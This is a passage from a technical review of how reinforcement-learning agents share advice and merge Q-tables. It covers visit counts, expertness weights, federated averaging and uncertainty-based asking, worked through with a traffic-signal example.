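Da Silva and colleagues call the visit count a "very coarse estimation of the policy quality". One reason is that an agent can visit a state many times without trying every action, as in the worked example. Their attackers chose actions at random 10 percent of the time. If the random draw covers all four actions, an action that the attacker does not currently rate highest has a 2.5 percent chance of being tried on each visit, and a 67 percent chance of still being untried after 16 visits.

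Suppose A has been in heavy traffic 16 times and has taken action 1 every time. If its table started at zero, the row is now (0.1, 0). AdHocVisit recommends the bad action 80 percent of the time and AdHocTD 31 percent. AdHocTD's figure depends on the low reward, since a larger reward would widen the gap between the two values even if the preference were just as untested.

Following advice can produce such a record. Suppose another advisor told A to take action 2 on each of the 16 visits, and A's table started at 1. The row is then (1, 0.6), and A recommends action 1, which it has never tried. AdHocTD gives this answer 77 percent of the time, because the starting value creates a gap of 0.4 between the two actions.

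Zhu, Leung and colleagues (2020), in *A Q-values Sharing Framework for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning under Budget Constraint*, detect this second case by counting updates. An agent answers only if it has updated its highest Q-value in the state many more times than the asker has updated its own. A has never updated its highest Q-value, the entry of 1, so it does not answer.

In the first case A would answer, since it has updated the entry of 0.1 sixteen times, but it would send the Q-value itself instead of a recommendation. An asker that already expects 0.6 from action 2 can see that 0.1 is worse, though one with an empty row would probably still favor action 1. Sending Q-values requires both agents to be reinforcement learners with similar reward functions. Zhu and colleagues report better results than earlier advising methods in three tasks, including Half Field Offense, with both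 limited and unlimited budgets.

An agent may settle on a poor policy even after trying every action. *Cautiously-Optimistic Knowledge Sharing for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ba, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested AdHocTD in a game where miners can collect stones or gold. A stone takes one step and earns 0.3. In the easier version of the game, gold earns 30, but only after ten steps at the mine, each with a penalty of 1. Ten steps of mining bring in about 20, compared with 3 for ten stones, but a miner that gives up early receives only penalties.

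Most miners learn to collect stones first. According to Ba and colleagues, the experienced AdHocTD agents then passed this preference on to the whole team. The visits were real and the stones earned a reward, so counting visits could not reveal the problem. The advice also made other miners less likely to discover the value of gold.

In a second game, agents had to divide themselves between cleaning a river and picking apples, which grow only if the river is clean. Agents without advice kept switching between the two jobs midway through training, and AdHocTD made this worse. *Learning to Teach in Cooperative Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points out that if teammates need different policies, an action that is best for the advisor can lower the team's total reward when the advisee takes it. More visits to a state by the advisor would not fix this, because its knowledge concerns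 its own role.

### Advice from a neighbouring state

Staying silent can also waste relevant experience, since in a large state space an advisor may never have visited the exact state but have visited a similar one many times. Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Differential Advising in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, let agents use advice from neighbouring states. They call two states neighbours if the differences between their components add up to at most 1.

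In one of their tasks, robots search a grid for victims. A robot's state describes the eight cells around it, with 0 for an empty cell and 1 for an obstacle. Two states that differ in a single cell are neighbours, so a robot that has visited one can give advice about the other.

An advisor must have visited the state, or a neighbour of it, at least as often as the asker has visited the state. If so, it answers with probability

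P_give = (1 − 1/√n) · √(remaining budget / initial budget)

With a full budget, the probability that an advisor answers is zero after one visit to a state and 75 percent after 16. Ye and colleagues require the visits because advice based on initial Q-values is useless and may do harm. Castagna likewise lists visit counters, along with confidence and performance, as criteria for comparing agents state by state.

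Taken literally, the printed rule for asking would prevent the agents from ever asking one another. An agent may ask only about a state it has visited at least N times, where N is a positive whole number. Before it contacts another agent, it looks in its own table for a neighbouring state. It has already visited the state it is asking about, which counts as a neighbour because it differs from itself by 0. This search would therefore always succeed, so the program probably worked differently.

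The advisor sends its Q-values for the neighbouring state, and the asker adds random noise to each. This technique comes from differential privacy, a method of answering questions about a dataset so that the answer hardly depends on any one record. The noise follows a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and long tails, with scale ΔQ/ε. ΔQ is the largest total difference between the Q-values of any two neighbouring states, and a smaller ε hides that difference more.

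A robot gains 10 for a victim and loses 5 for an obstacle, a difference of 15. Ye and colleagues multiply this by the learning rate of 0.2 to get a ΔQ of 3. They set ε to 1, so the noise has a scale of 3. That is large enough to reverse the order of two actions 28 percent of the time when the advisor's entries for them differ by 3.

The noise averages zero and contains no information about the asker's state, so it cannot turn advice for one state into good advice for another. Ye and colleagues offer a proof that differential advising raises average reward with high probability. However, the proof compares Q-values with and without noise, not the rewards that agents earn, and its bound is positive only for probabilities below one half.

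Advice based on a different state is still right if the same action is best in both states. This is guaranteed when each action's true value differs by at most d between the two states and the best action in the advisor's state leads the second-best by more than 2d. A robot can only move up, down, left or right, so an obstacle in a diagonal cell does not affect the result of its next move, but with an obstacle directly above it, the robot will collide if it follows advice to go up.

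The threshold of 1 also depends on how the designer encodes the state. In the worked example, if 0 stands for light traffic and 1 for heavy, the two are neighbours. A could then answer B's question about heavy traffic from its light-traffic row and give the same ill advice, now supported by 1,000 visits. The best action there leads by only 0.1, while the values differ by up to 0.8 between the two conditions.

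The traffic shares of 2002 give a similar result. In the order north, south, east and west, the states (0.6, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.1, 0.6, 0.1) differ by 0.8, so they are neighbours. Nunes and Oliveira's fixed rule would give the north and south lanes 75 percent of the green time in the first state and 25 percent in the second. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that actions that are good on a rainy day can be bad on a sunny day, and propose, as future work, giving the components of a state different weights.

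They compared their method with AdHocTD and with learning alone, averaging results over 500 runs. With fixed targets, their robots needed up to 10 percent fewer steps than robots using AdHocTD and up to 20 percent fewer than robots without advice. Their robots also hit up to 15 percent fewer obstacles than those using AdHocTD and up to 25 percent fewer than those without advice. These figures do not match the paper's summary, which gives larger reductions of 15 to 20 percent and 40 percent for all three versions of the search task.

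In a second task, factories decided whether to pass incoming items on to one another. Differential advising earned 10 to 15 percent more reward than AdHocTD and 20 to 30 percent more than learning alone. But unlike AdHocTD, it uses neighbouring states, adds noise, sends Q-values instead of actions and lets agents consult their own tables. The results do not show which of these differences helped.

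### Later rules for who may answer

Ba and colleagues' own system, CONS, loosens the visit requirement. An agent may answer if it has visited the state more often than the asker *or* has a higher best Q-value there. The second condition can let an agent answer about a state it has never visited, if its starting Q-value was optimistic. CONS weights each advisor by its visit count and the certainty of its policy, but it scales the weights to add up to 1, so an advisor that answers alone gets full weight even with zero visits.

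The way CONS uses advice limits the harm an inexperienced advisor can do. An advisor reports its best and worst actions with their probabilities, and the asker moves its own probabilities part of the way towards them. In a row the advisor has never updated, all actions are equally likely, so its advice can only make the asker's probabilities more even. In the easier mining game, CONS reached AdHocTD's performance in half as many episodes and used about 30 percent as much of the request budget. The curves are averages over five runs.

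The more recent *CCKS* (Zu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) objects that an experienced teacher's opinion may be useless to an agent in a totally different scenario. An agent may answer only if it has seen the asker's observation at least once and its Q-values are at least as decisive as the asker's. Its value for the observation must also lie between the asker's lowest and highest Q-values.

Requiring only one earlier visit is a weak test of experience, and the range condition can exclude the wrong agents. If B's row for heavy traffic is (0.1, 0.6), the range condition correctly silences an advisor whose row is (0.05, 0) after one visit. But if the asker's row is still (0, 0), the range contains only zero, so the condition also silences an advisor that has correctly learned a value of 0.6. With neural networks, the range is rarely a single point, but it may be narrow early in training.

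Zu and colleagues give more weight to advisors whose view of the game resembles the asker's. The asker chooses its own actions, but it draws again if it picks one of the actions the advisors rate lowest, and it receives a small extra reward for actions they rate highly. In StarCraft II battles and simulated football, with five runs per method, CCKS did better overall than AdHocTD and CONS. Zu and colleagues measured the contributions of four parts of the system by removing them one at a time, but they did not test the visit check this way.

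Such a check only works if observations recur. Ba and colleagues consider CONS suitable only for discrete tasks, partly because it relies on counts. A StarCraft observation includes continuous distances to other units, so exact repeats are rare. Unless the program groups similar observations together, requiring even one earlier visit could keep almost every advisor from answering.

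## Merging whole Q-tables: equal, expertness-based and visit-based weights

Agents that exchange whole Q-tables can combine everything they have learned in one step, instead of asking about one state at a time. In one of Tan's experiments, two hunters averaged their tables entry by entry every 10, 50 or 200 steps, and both continued with the average. At all three intervals they learned faster than hunters that worked alone, although both kinds eventually performed equally well. Later researchers call this method strategy sharing or simple averaging.

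### What averaging does to an empty row

In the worked example, agent A has met only light traffic, so its heavy-traffic row is still (0, 0). Agent C has tried both actions in heavy traffic and has the correct row, (0.1, 0.6). The average of the two rows is (0.05, 0.30), which still ranks action 2 first. If an advisee instead asked A for an action in heavy traffic, A would choose at random, or always choose action 1 if its program breaks ties by taking the first entry.

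An empty row adds the same amount to every entry of the average, so it cannot change their order, whatever the uniform starting value and however many inexperienced agents there are. If nine agents like A merge with one C, the row becomes (0.01, 0.06) and action 2 still has the higher value.

Merging can change the order of the actions in a state if an agent has tried only some of them. Agent B always takes action 2, so its light-traffic row is (0, 0.8). Agent A has tried both actions there, and its row, (0.9, 0.8), correctly favours action 1. The average of the two rows is (0.45, 0.80), which favours action 2 because it counts B's zero as if B had tried action 1 and earned nothing.

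Even when averaging preserves the order of the actions, the smaller values make agents choose the worse action more often. This affects agents that, like Tan's, draw their actions at random, because their choices become more random as the entries get closer together. With a temperature of 0.1, an agent using C's row picks the worse action less than 1 percent of the time. With the average of A's and C's rows, it does so 8 percent of the time, and with the average of ten tables, 38 percent.

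The smaller values also affect choices in earlier states. Suppose the discount is 0.5. Action 1 earns 0.9 now and leads to heavy traffic, which is worth 0.6. Action 2 earns 0.7 now and leads to light traffic, which is worth 0.9. Action 1 is therefore worth 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.20, and action 2 is worth 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 1.15. If heavy traffic has a value of 0.30 in the merged table instead of 0.6, action 1 appears to be worth 1.05, and the agent chooses action 2.

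### Weighting tables by expertness

Nili Ahmadabadi and Asadpour (2002), in *Expertness Based Cooperative Q-Learning*, object that equal averaging ignores differences in skill and experience. It also makes all the tables identical, which leaves the group less able to adapt when the environment changes. In their method, weighted strategy sharing, each agent learns alone for a while and then replaces its table with a weighted average of all the agents' tables. The weights depend on each agent's "expertness", a single number that Nili Ahmadabadi and Asadpour calculated in six ways, mostly from the rewards and punishments the agent had received.

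They compared three rules for turning expertness into weights. "Learning from all" appears to divide each agent's expertness by the group's total. A variant first shifts the expertness values so that no weight is negative. "Learning from experts" uses only the tables of agents more expert than the learner. Nili Ahmadabadi, Asadpour and Nakano (2001), in *Cooperative Q-learning*, give its weights for learner i as

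- 1 − α for the learner's own table,
- α · (e_j − e_i) / Σ (e_k − e_i) for the table of a more expert agent j,
- 0 for all other tables.

Here e is expertness, and α, the "impressibility", sets how much the learner relies on others. The weights add up to 1 if the sum runs over only the more expert agents. The experiments set α to 0.7. With that value, a learner with an expertness of 10 and teammates at 30 and 60 gives its own table a weight of 0.3 and theirs weights of 0.2 and 0.5.

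Taken literally, this rule would leave the most expert agent with 0.3 times its own table and nothing from the others. In *Co-operative Q-Learning*, a report on a student project that reimplemented the method, Blackmore gives that agent's own table a weight of 1, presumably the intended value.

### Results with hunters and prey

Three hunters, each in its own simulated environment, learned to catch a prey that moved either at random or away from the hunter. A hunter received a reward of 5 or 10 for a capture and a punishment between 0.01 and 1 for every other move. The hunters merged their Q-tables after every 50 trials, up to 1,000 trials in total. The first hunter had six trials for every three of the second and one of the third, so that their experience would be unequal.

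The table shows how much merging Q-tables improved the performance of hunters with unequal experience, compared with hunters that learned alone. A negative number means that merging did harm. All the weighted methods in the table use learning from experts.

| Expertness measure | What it counts | Random prey | Fleeing prey |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (equal averaging) | Nothing | −2.7% | −7.6% |
| Normal | Rewards minus punishments | −15.3% | −51.2% |
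| Gradient | Rewards minus punishments since the last merge | −7.5% | −47.5% |
| Average move | Inverse of the number of moves per capture | −6.3% | −0.7% |
| Absolute | Rewards plus punishments | +7.6% | +13.9% |
| Positive | Rewards only | +9.9% | +14.2% |
| Negative | Punishments only | +8.3% | +14.4% |

The Normal measure is the closest of the six to a performance score, and it did the most harm. The most experienced hunter had made the most moves and so collected the most punishments, which gave it the lowest total. The other hunters therefore learned from the least experienced one. As with the advisors in the 2002 traffic experiment, a good total partly reflected how little difficulty an agent had met.

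The same measure helped under "learning from all", but by accident. If the three hunters' totals are −60, −30 and −10, dividing each by their sum gives weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the most punished hunter has the most influence.

The Absolute, Positive and Negative measures helped with all three weighting rules. Positive grows with every reward, Negative with every punishment and Absolute with both, so all three partly measure the amount of experience. Nili Ahmadabadi and colleagues justify counting punishments on the grounds that an agent that has failed often may not know the way to the goal but does know which ways don't lead there.

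But the Negative measure can fail later in training. Once the most experienced hunter has learned to catch the prey, it is rarely punished, while a novice continues to collect punishments and overtakes it in expertness on this measure. The good hunter then has to learn from the novice, and the whole group gets worse. Nili Ahmadabadi and Asadpour recommend that agents stop merging at that point if punishments are large.

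When all hunters had the same number of trials, none of the methods in the table changed the results by more than about 3 percent. Two other methods, in which hunters sent only their positive or only their negative entries to save communication, did much worse. Receivers treated the missing entries as zero, so they could not distinguish an entry that had not been sent from an action worth zero. With equal experience and a fleeing prey, sending only negative entries made performance 65 percent worse than learning alone.

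In another test, Nili Ahmadabadi and Asadpour filled the second hunter's table with random numbers between 0 and 1. Equal averaging and the Normal, Absolute and Negative measures were the most sensitive to this, while Positive and Average move were among the least sensitive. One likely reason is that a hunter with a random table wanders and collects punishments, which Absolute and Negative count as expertness. None of the six measures is calculated from the table itself.

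Expertness weights also worked in a task where pairs of robots learned to push an object to a target. Without merging, the pairs needed 25.0 to 27.9 moves, depending on the punishment. Equal averaging reduced this only slightly, to between 24.8 and 26.9. The Normal, Absolute, Positive and Negative measures all reduced it to between 20.5 and 22.5. The Normal measure probably did no harm here because a trained pair earned 10 for reaching the target and lost at most about 3 on the way, so experience raised its total.

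### One number for the whole table

An expertness value applies to every row of an agent's table, including rows the agent has never used. A has spent 1,000 cycles in light traffic and earned 890 in total. If C has run for 500 cycles, it has earned at most 450, so A counts as the expert. Under learning from experts with α at 0.7, C's heavy-traffic row then becomes

0.3 × (0.1, 0.6) + 0.7 × (0, 0) = (0.03, 0.18)

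C loses 70 percent of what it had learned about heavy traffic, compared with 50 percent under equal averaging. A needs C's knowledge most, but it takes nothing from C because C is less expert, so A's row stays empty.

Expertness weights can also reverse a ranking of actions that equal averaging would preserve. Suppose all entries start at 1, and A has been in heavy traffic often enough to learn the value of action 2 but has never tried action 1, so its row is (1, 0.6). An equal average with C's row gives (0.55, 0.60), which still correctly ranks action 2 higher. Weights of 0.7 for A and 0.3 for C give (0.73, 0.60), and C would switch to action 1, which is worse.

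### Judging expertness by area

In *An extension of weighted strategy sharing in cooperative Q-learning for specialized agents*, Eshgh and Ahmadabadi (2002) therefore measured expertness over the whole table, a part of it, or a single state. In their main test, as Blackmore describes it, robots learned in a maze with three sections, each with its own goal, and obstacles usually kept a robot in the section where it started. When the robots merged their tables using expertness by section or by state, they needed less than half as many steps to reach a goal as before. When they used one expertness value for the whole table, they needed slightly more steps than without merging.

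Measuring expertness separately for each state corrects the merge between A and C. If each agent counts only the rewards and punishments it received in heavy traffic, A's expertness there is zero. C keeps its row, and A's row becomes 0.7 × (0.1, 0.6) = (0.07, 0.42). With α at 1, the value Blackmore used, A would copy C's row exactly.

Blackmore repeated the experiment with three agents that each practised in one section for 50 trials and then had to find a goal from all three starting points. Without merging, two of the three did badly at each starting point until they had learned the new section. With merging by state, all three did well almost immediately, though the agent that already knew the section did not improve. In an ordinary maze where all agents had practised equally, merging made no noticeable difference.

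An agent that followed the highest entry in each row of a merged table could go in a circle, because neighbouring rows could come from agents that had learned different routes. Agents that stopped learning after the merge got stuck, while those that kept learning lowered the values along the loop with each lap and eventually found a way out.

Blackmore also tested agents whose experience was out of date. Two of three agents had learned routes through doors that were later closed, but their expertness was as high as that of the third, which had a valid route. Performance fell after the merge but recovered within about ten trials. Giving older experience less weight helped in a more contrived maze, where outdated values could do more damage.

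In *A Study on Expertise of Agents and Its Effects on Cooperative Q-Learning*, Araabi, Mastoureshgh and Ahmadabadi (2007) call the part of the task that an agent knows well its "area of expertise". They developed an algorithm that finds this area from the agent's movements between states, and they argue that expertness measured for each state also reveals it implicitly. In tasks with several goals, their three methods of merging Q-tables by area of expertise outperformed learning alone, equal averaging and the original weighted method.

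Expertness by state can still hide an action that an agent has never tried. If B has spent more time than A in light traffic, it counts as the expert there, although it has only ever taken action 2. A's row changes from (0.9, 0.8) to

0.3 × (0.9, 0.8) + 0.7 × (0, 0.8) = (0.27, 0.80)

and A switches to the worse action. To prevent this, the weights have to differ for each pair of state and action.

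### Federated Q-learning: coverage by each agent and by the group

In federated learning, agents keep their raw records to themselves and send summaries to a central server. *The Blessing of Heterogeneity in Federated Q-Learning* (Woo, Joshi and Chi, 2023) studies a version in which K agents learn in identical environments, each following its own fixed policy and updating its own Q-table. After a set number of steps, the server merges the tables, and all agents restart from the merged one.

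The analysis measures coverage by the share of time that an agent spends on each state-action pair in the long run. Suppose A spends 90 percent of its time on action 1 in light traffic and 10 percent on action 2, while C divides its time equally among all four pairs:

| Agent | Light, action 1 | Light, action 2 | Heavy, action 1 | Heavy, action 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
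| C | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Average | 0.575 | 0.175 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

Coverage by each agent, μ_min, is the smallest share that any agent has for any pair. It is zero here because A never meets heavy traffic. Coverage by the group, μ_avg, is the smallest number in the row of averages, which is 0.125 here. It is above zero whenever each pair has at least one agent that keeps visiting it.

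An earlier analysis of the same method required μ_min to be above zero, so a single agent like A would have made its guarantee void. Woo and colleagues prove that μ_avg is enough. With equal averaging, the number of steps each agent needs is at most of the order of

C_het / (K · μ_avg · (1 − γ)⁵ · ε²)

where γ is the discount and ε is the largest error allowed in any entry of the final table. C_het measures how unevenly the agents share the work. For each pair, it divides an agent's share by the group's average share, and C_het is the largest of these ratios. With visit-based weights, C_het disappears:

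1 / (K · μ_avg · (1 − γ)⁵ · ε²)

Both formulas leave out logarithmic factors and the extra steps needed at start-up. More agents and better coverage of the group's least visited state-action pair reduce the number of steps required, while halving the allowed error quadruples that number. Under equal averaging, the number also grows when knowledge is concentrated in a few agents.

For A and C, C_het is 0.25/0.125 = 2. The part of the bound that depends on coverage and the number of agents is 2/(2 × 0.125) = 8 with equal averaging and 4 with visit-based weights. For C alone, the corresponding part of the best single-agent bound is 1/0.25 = 4. Including A's empty rows therefore leaves this part of the bound unchanged with visit-based weights and doubles it with equal averaging. If only one agent visits a certain pair, C_het can be as large as K, which cancels the benefit of having K agents.

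These guarantees assume that an action in a given state has the same effects for every agent, which was not always true for Oliveira and Nunes's agents. Extra visits to a crossing that works differently would give the wrong values more weight.

### How visit-based weights work

For each pair, an agent's weight depends on N, the number of times it has visited the pair since the last merge:

weight of agent k = (1 − η)^(−N_k) / Σ (1 − η)^(−N_j)

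Here η is the learning rate. With η = 0.1, each visit removes a tenth of the remaining error in an entry (on average, if rewards vary). After 20 visits, about 12 percent of the error (0.9²⁰) is left. The formula weights each agent by the inverse of the fraction left. An agent with 20 visits therefore counts about 8.2 times as much as an agent with none, so their weights are 0.89 and 0.11.

A weight of 0.11 for an agent without any recent experience is tolerable because all the agents restarted from the same table. The inexperienced agent's entry is still the last shared value, which already contains what the others had learned before. Its weight slows the next change to the shared entry but doesn't pull the entry towards a value of its own.

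The table shows this for action 2 in heavy traffic. The action is worth 0.6, the discount is zero, and the shared entry starts at 0. Between merges, C tries the action 20 times and A never does.

| | Equal averaging | Visit-based weights |
|---|---|---|
| After the first merge | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| After the second merge | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| After the third merge | 0.49 | 0.59 |

Both columns approach 0.6. Each merge leaves 56 percent of the error with equal averaging but only 22 percent with visit-based weights. If C had no heavy traffic between two merges, both agents would hold the same entry and the merge would not change it.

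The light-traffic row that equal averaging reversed also recovers. Suppose A tries both actions there 20 times each between merges, while B tries only action 2, also 20 times. With visit-based weights, action 1 leads after the first merge, at 0.705 against 0.703. With equal averaging, action 2 leads until the fourth merge.

The formula would be less safe if the agents did not restart from a common table. An entry without recent visits could then hold old bad advice, which would enter the merged table with a weight of 0.11. Visit counts also don't help if light and heavy traffic share one row, because A's 20 visits in light traffic would then outweigh C's five in heavy traffic by 0.83 to 0.17.

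Woo and colleagues tested both kinds of averaging in 100 simulations of an artificial problem with 2 states, 20 actions and 20 agents. Each agent always took the same action, so it visited only 2 of the 40 state-action pairs, and no other agent visited those two. With a merge every 50 steps, both methods approached the correct table, but equal averaging was much slower because 19 of the 20 tables contributed nothing useful to each entry.

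Even visit-based weights gave the experienced agent only about 0.16 of the total weight, compared with 0.05 under equal averaging. This follows from its roughly 25 visits to each of its two pairs between merges and the learning rate of 0.05 that Woo and colleagues used. The method works through repeated merges from a common table rather than by letting the expert decide each entry.

The interval between merges also affected performance. When the agents merged after every step, the two methods performed about equally well, because the tables barely diverge in one step. As the interval grew, equal averaging got worse, while visit-based averaging improved up to 50 steps and then declined. Merging more often requires more communication, and *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* describes what seems to be a fundamental trade-off between the number of samples agents need and how much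 they must communicate. Visit-based weights double the size of each message, because every agent has to send its counts along with its table.

### Pairs that no agent has visited

If no agent has visited a pair, μ_avg is zero and both bounds become infinite. All the counts are zero, so the server weights the agents equally and averages identical copies of the starting value. Other weights would give the same average, because no agent has learned anything about the pair.

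*Q-Measure-Learning for Continuous State RL* (2026) describes a single learner that manages stock levels. When it explored only low levels, its value estimates were accurate there but wrong at high levels. If every member of a group had explored only low levels, their merged table would also be wrong at high levels.

The server could at least detect such a gap by adding up the visit counts from all agents since training began. A total of zero would mean that no agent had visited the pair.

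*Exploration via Exploitation* (2026) examines how a group can avoid gaps without deliberate exploration. Its agents have different rewards, so they pursue different goals, and they share an estimate of which states follow which actions. Under an assumption about how diverse the rewards are, the agents together cover every pair even if each always takes the action that looks best to it. After k episodes, the group's count for any pair is at least

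½ (k − 1) · M · λ_min − ln(2SAH/δ)

with high probability. M is the number of agents, λ_min measures how well their different goals cover the least visited pair, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, H is the number of steps in an episode, and δ is the allowed chance of failure. The guaranteed count grows in proportion to the number of episodes. But a positive λ_min already assumes that some agent's goals lead it to each pair. Controllers that all pursue the same reward may lack this diversity, and different goals would not bring heavy traffic to a crossing that never gets any.

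### When some agents send false values

Visit-based weights also rely on every agent to report its table and counts correctly. Maity and Mitra (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Trajectories*, assume that a minority of agents may send arbitrary values. In their method, agents keep their tables fixed between merges. Each agent uses the shared table to estimate what every entry should be, averaging over all its visits to that state-action pair. The server then discards extreme estimates, averages the rest and updates the shared table once.

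In the basic version, an agent that has not visited a pair during the interval sends a zero. This would be a serious problem for rare conditions. If only one agent out of 20 had met heavy traffic, the server might discard its estimate of 0.6, the only real information, as an outlier among 19 zeros. The basic version avoids this by assuming that every agent can visit every pair and that each interval is long enough for them to do so.

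For agents with partial coverage, Maity and Mitra introduce "source agents", the agents that visit a given state-action pair in the long run. The server merges only their estimates for that pair, so empty entries no longer affect the result. The server must therefore know the source agents for every pair, which again requires reliable information about each agent's coverage.

Coverage by the group is no longer sufficient, because if all the source agents for a pair are corrupted, the server has no way to learn its value. Maity and Mitra therefore require that corrupted agents remain a minority among the source agents for every pair. Their guarantee also requires the number of source agents for each pair to be at least

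2 · log(16 · T · |S| · |A| / δ)

where T is the number of samples per agent and |S| · |A| is the number of entries in the table. For the crossing of 2002, with 6,006 entries, 80,000 decisions per agent and a 5 percent chance of failure, this comes to 52 source agents for every entry. Woo and colleagues need only one agent that has experienced heavy traffic, provided that it reports honestly.

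## Neural-network advisors: detecting inexperience without a table

The safeguards for Q-tables rely on separate entries, each with its own starting value and visit count. A neural network instead computes the values for every state from one shared set of weights, so it gives specific values even for states the agent has never visited.

Suppose A replaces its table with the simplest kind of learned function, a straight line for each action. The state is now one number, x, the share of the lanes that cars fill, and A has met only values between 0 and 0.2. The lines that fit A's experience could be

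value of action 1 = 0.91 − 0.1x

value of action 2 = 0.80

B then asks about lanes that are 90 percent full. The lines give 0.82 for action 1 and 0.80 for action 2, so A recommends action 1, and B earns 0.1. Researchers use the term *extrapolation* for producing an output for an input unlike anything in the training data. A neural network can fit more complicated curves than a straight line, but no reward has corrected those curves beyond its data. A program could have noticed the tie produced by the blank row in A's table, but the lines produce a preference and a plausible value.

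Each of the three network learners in Nunes and Oliveira's 2002 experiment returned a definite share of green time for a traffic jam, whether or not it had ever encountered one. Today's language-model teachers also give definite answers regardless of their experience. Visit counts like those of the robot-soccer agents only work when states recur, so researchers have looked for substitutes.

### Disagreement among several value estimates

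One substitute is to train several estimates of the same values and check whether they agree. *Uncertainty-Aware Action Advising for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Da Silva, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues, 2020) used this to decide when a student should ask for advice. Its method, RCMP, gives the student's network several output layers, called heads. The heads share the earlier layers, but each starts from different random weights and makes its own estimate of every action's value. Training pulls the heads towards the same targets, so they come to agree in states the student has often met.

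The student's uncertainty in state s is the variance of the estimates across the heads, averaged over the actions:

μ(s) = Σ var(Q₁(s, a), …, Q_h(s, a)) / number of actions

Here h is the number of heads, which was five in the experiments. The example below uses invented numbers for a state that is new to the student.

| | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | Head 4 | Head 5 | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
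| Action 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| Action 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.04 |

The uncertainty is 0.12, above the threshold of 0.11 that Da Silva and colleagues set in their grid task, so the student would ask for advice. A network with a single head would output one number per action, perhaps close to the means, with no indication of how poorly founded those numbers were.

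Disagreement reveals extrapolation only if the estimates can differ outside the data. Five straight lines fitted to plenty of data from light traffic would be nearly identical, and all would give about 0.82 for action 1 in lanes that are 90 percent full. Heads that share most of a network could also all make the same mistake. Da Silva and colleagues suggest training each head on a different random part of the data, because too much shared training can artificially reduce the variance.

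They tested RCMP on a grid with holes, where the teacher followed the best possible policy, and in the video game Pong, where the teacher was a trained agent that had won a game 21–0. They compared it with no advice, advice at random moments, and importance advising. On the grid, over 200 repetitions, RCMP tied with importance advising for the best performance while using less advice, although the paper's abstract reports that RCMP did better. In Pong, it did better than all three, again with less advice than the other advised students. The Pong result is based on 20 repetitions, and the plotted bands are only 60 percent confidence intervals.

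RCMP measures the uncertainty of the agent asking for advice. Da Silva and colleagues assume only that the teacher's policy is significantly better than random, but a policy can be better on average and still be worse in some states. If traffic is heavy a tenth of the time, A averages 0.82 with action 1 and a random policy averages 0.80, yet A does worse than random in every heavy cycle. RCMP would also lead B to ask for advice mainly in heavy traffic, where A's advice is harmful, because B meets light traffic more often and its heads agree there first.

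An advisor could use the same heads to estimate its own uncertainty and decline to answer when they disagree. RCMP does not do this, because it assumes the student can see the teacher's actions but not its inner workings.

### Error in predicting a random network

Random network distillation detects unfamiliar states without estimating rewards. It uses two networks, a target and a predictor. The target has fixed random weights and turns each state into an arbitrary list of numbers. The predictor learns to reproduce those numbers for the states it trains on. A large prediction error suggests that the predictor has had little training on similar states.

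*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) introduced the technique as a way to encourage exploration and includes a test on images of handwritten digits. The predictor was trained on a mixture of zeros and one other digit, in varying proportions. Its error on new images of the other digit fell as the training set included more examples of it. The error therefore works somewhat like a visit count in reverse, but it also covers images that never repeat exactly. The paper raises the objection that a powerful enough training method could find a predictor that matches the target on every input, so that the error would be zero everywhere and every state would look familiar.

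In *Teaching on a Budget in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Ilhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana used this error in place of visit counts among agents that advise one another. A year later, Ilhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana (2020), in *Student-Initiated Action Advising via Advice Novelty*, changed what the error measures. The student goes through these steps:

1. It computes the prediction error for its current state.
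2. It divides the error by a fixed threshold, which gives the probability of asking. With a threshold of 0.001, as in their grid task, an error of 0.0004 means a 40 percent chance.
3. If it asks, it follows the teacher's action and trains the predictor once on this state.
4. If it doesn't ask, it leaves the predictor unchanged.

A low error therefore means that the student has already received advice in similar states, regardless of how often it has visited them without advice. Ilhan and colleagues call this measure "advice novelty" to distinguish it from state novelty, for which the predictor trains on everything the student learns from.

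They showed why the distinction matters by letting the teacher join a grid task only after 25,000 of 100,000 steps. By then, students that relied on uncertainty or state novelty had settled on poor policies, and they ignored the teacher because their states no longer seemed new. Students that used advice novelty still asked for advice and learned. An advisor could have the same problem as the students that stopped asking, because it can know a state thoroughly and still act badly there, like the miners that collected stones instead of gold.

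The main comparison used five small versions of Atari games. The table shows average final scores relative to those of students that asked for advice at every step until their budget ran out.

| When the student asks | Budget of 50,000 | Budget of 250,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Never | −35.0% | −33.0% |
| At random | +5.6% | +15.9% |
| When its values are uncertain | +9.7% | +12.1% |
| When the state is new | +17.0% | +10.8% |
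| When the advice is new | +20.3% | +17.1% |

Advice novelty performed best with both budgets, but its lead over state novelty at the smaller budget was not statistically significant in any single game. At the larger budget, asking at random was almost as good, and both random asking and the uncertainty rule led to faster learning over the whole run than advice novelty did.

In the grid task, too much advice harmed students even though the advice was perfect and always followed the shortest path. Students that asked at every step did far worse with a budget of 50,000 requests, half the length of the run, than with 5,000. Ilhan and colleagues explain that these students rarely acted on their own policy and so lacked useful experience. Such a student could later become a poor advisor, since it has little experience beyond its teacher's path.

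Ilhan and colleagues assume a competent teacher with a fixed policy, so advice novelty measures neither agent's competence. Earlier states can also become novel again, because the predictor trains on one state at a time and partly forgets the others. This helps a student, which can ask about those states again, but an advisor that judged its own experience this way might refuse to advise on states it knew well.

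### Uncertainty on both sides

Two years later, *Methodical Advice Collection and Reuse in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sahir, Das and colleagues, 2022) gave the student two measures of uncertainty, one for itself and one for a copy of the teacher. The student trains the copy on the teacher's past answers and consults the copy when it cannot ask the teacher.

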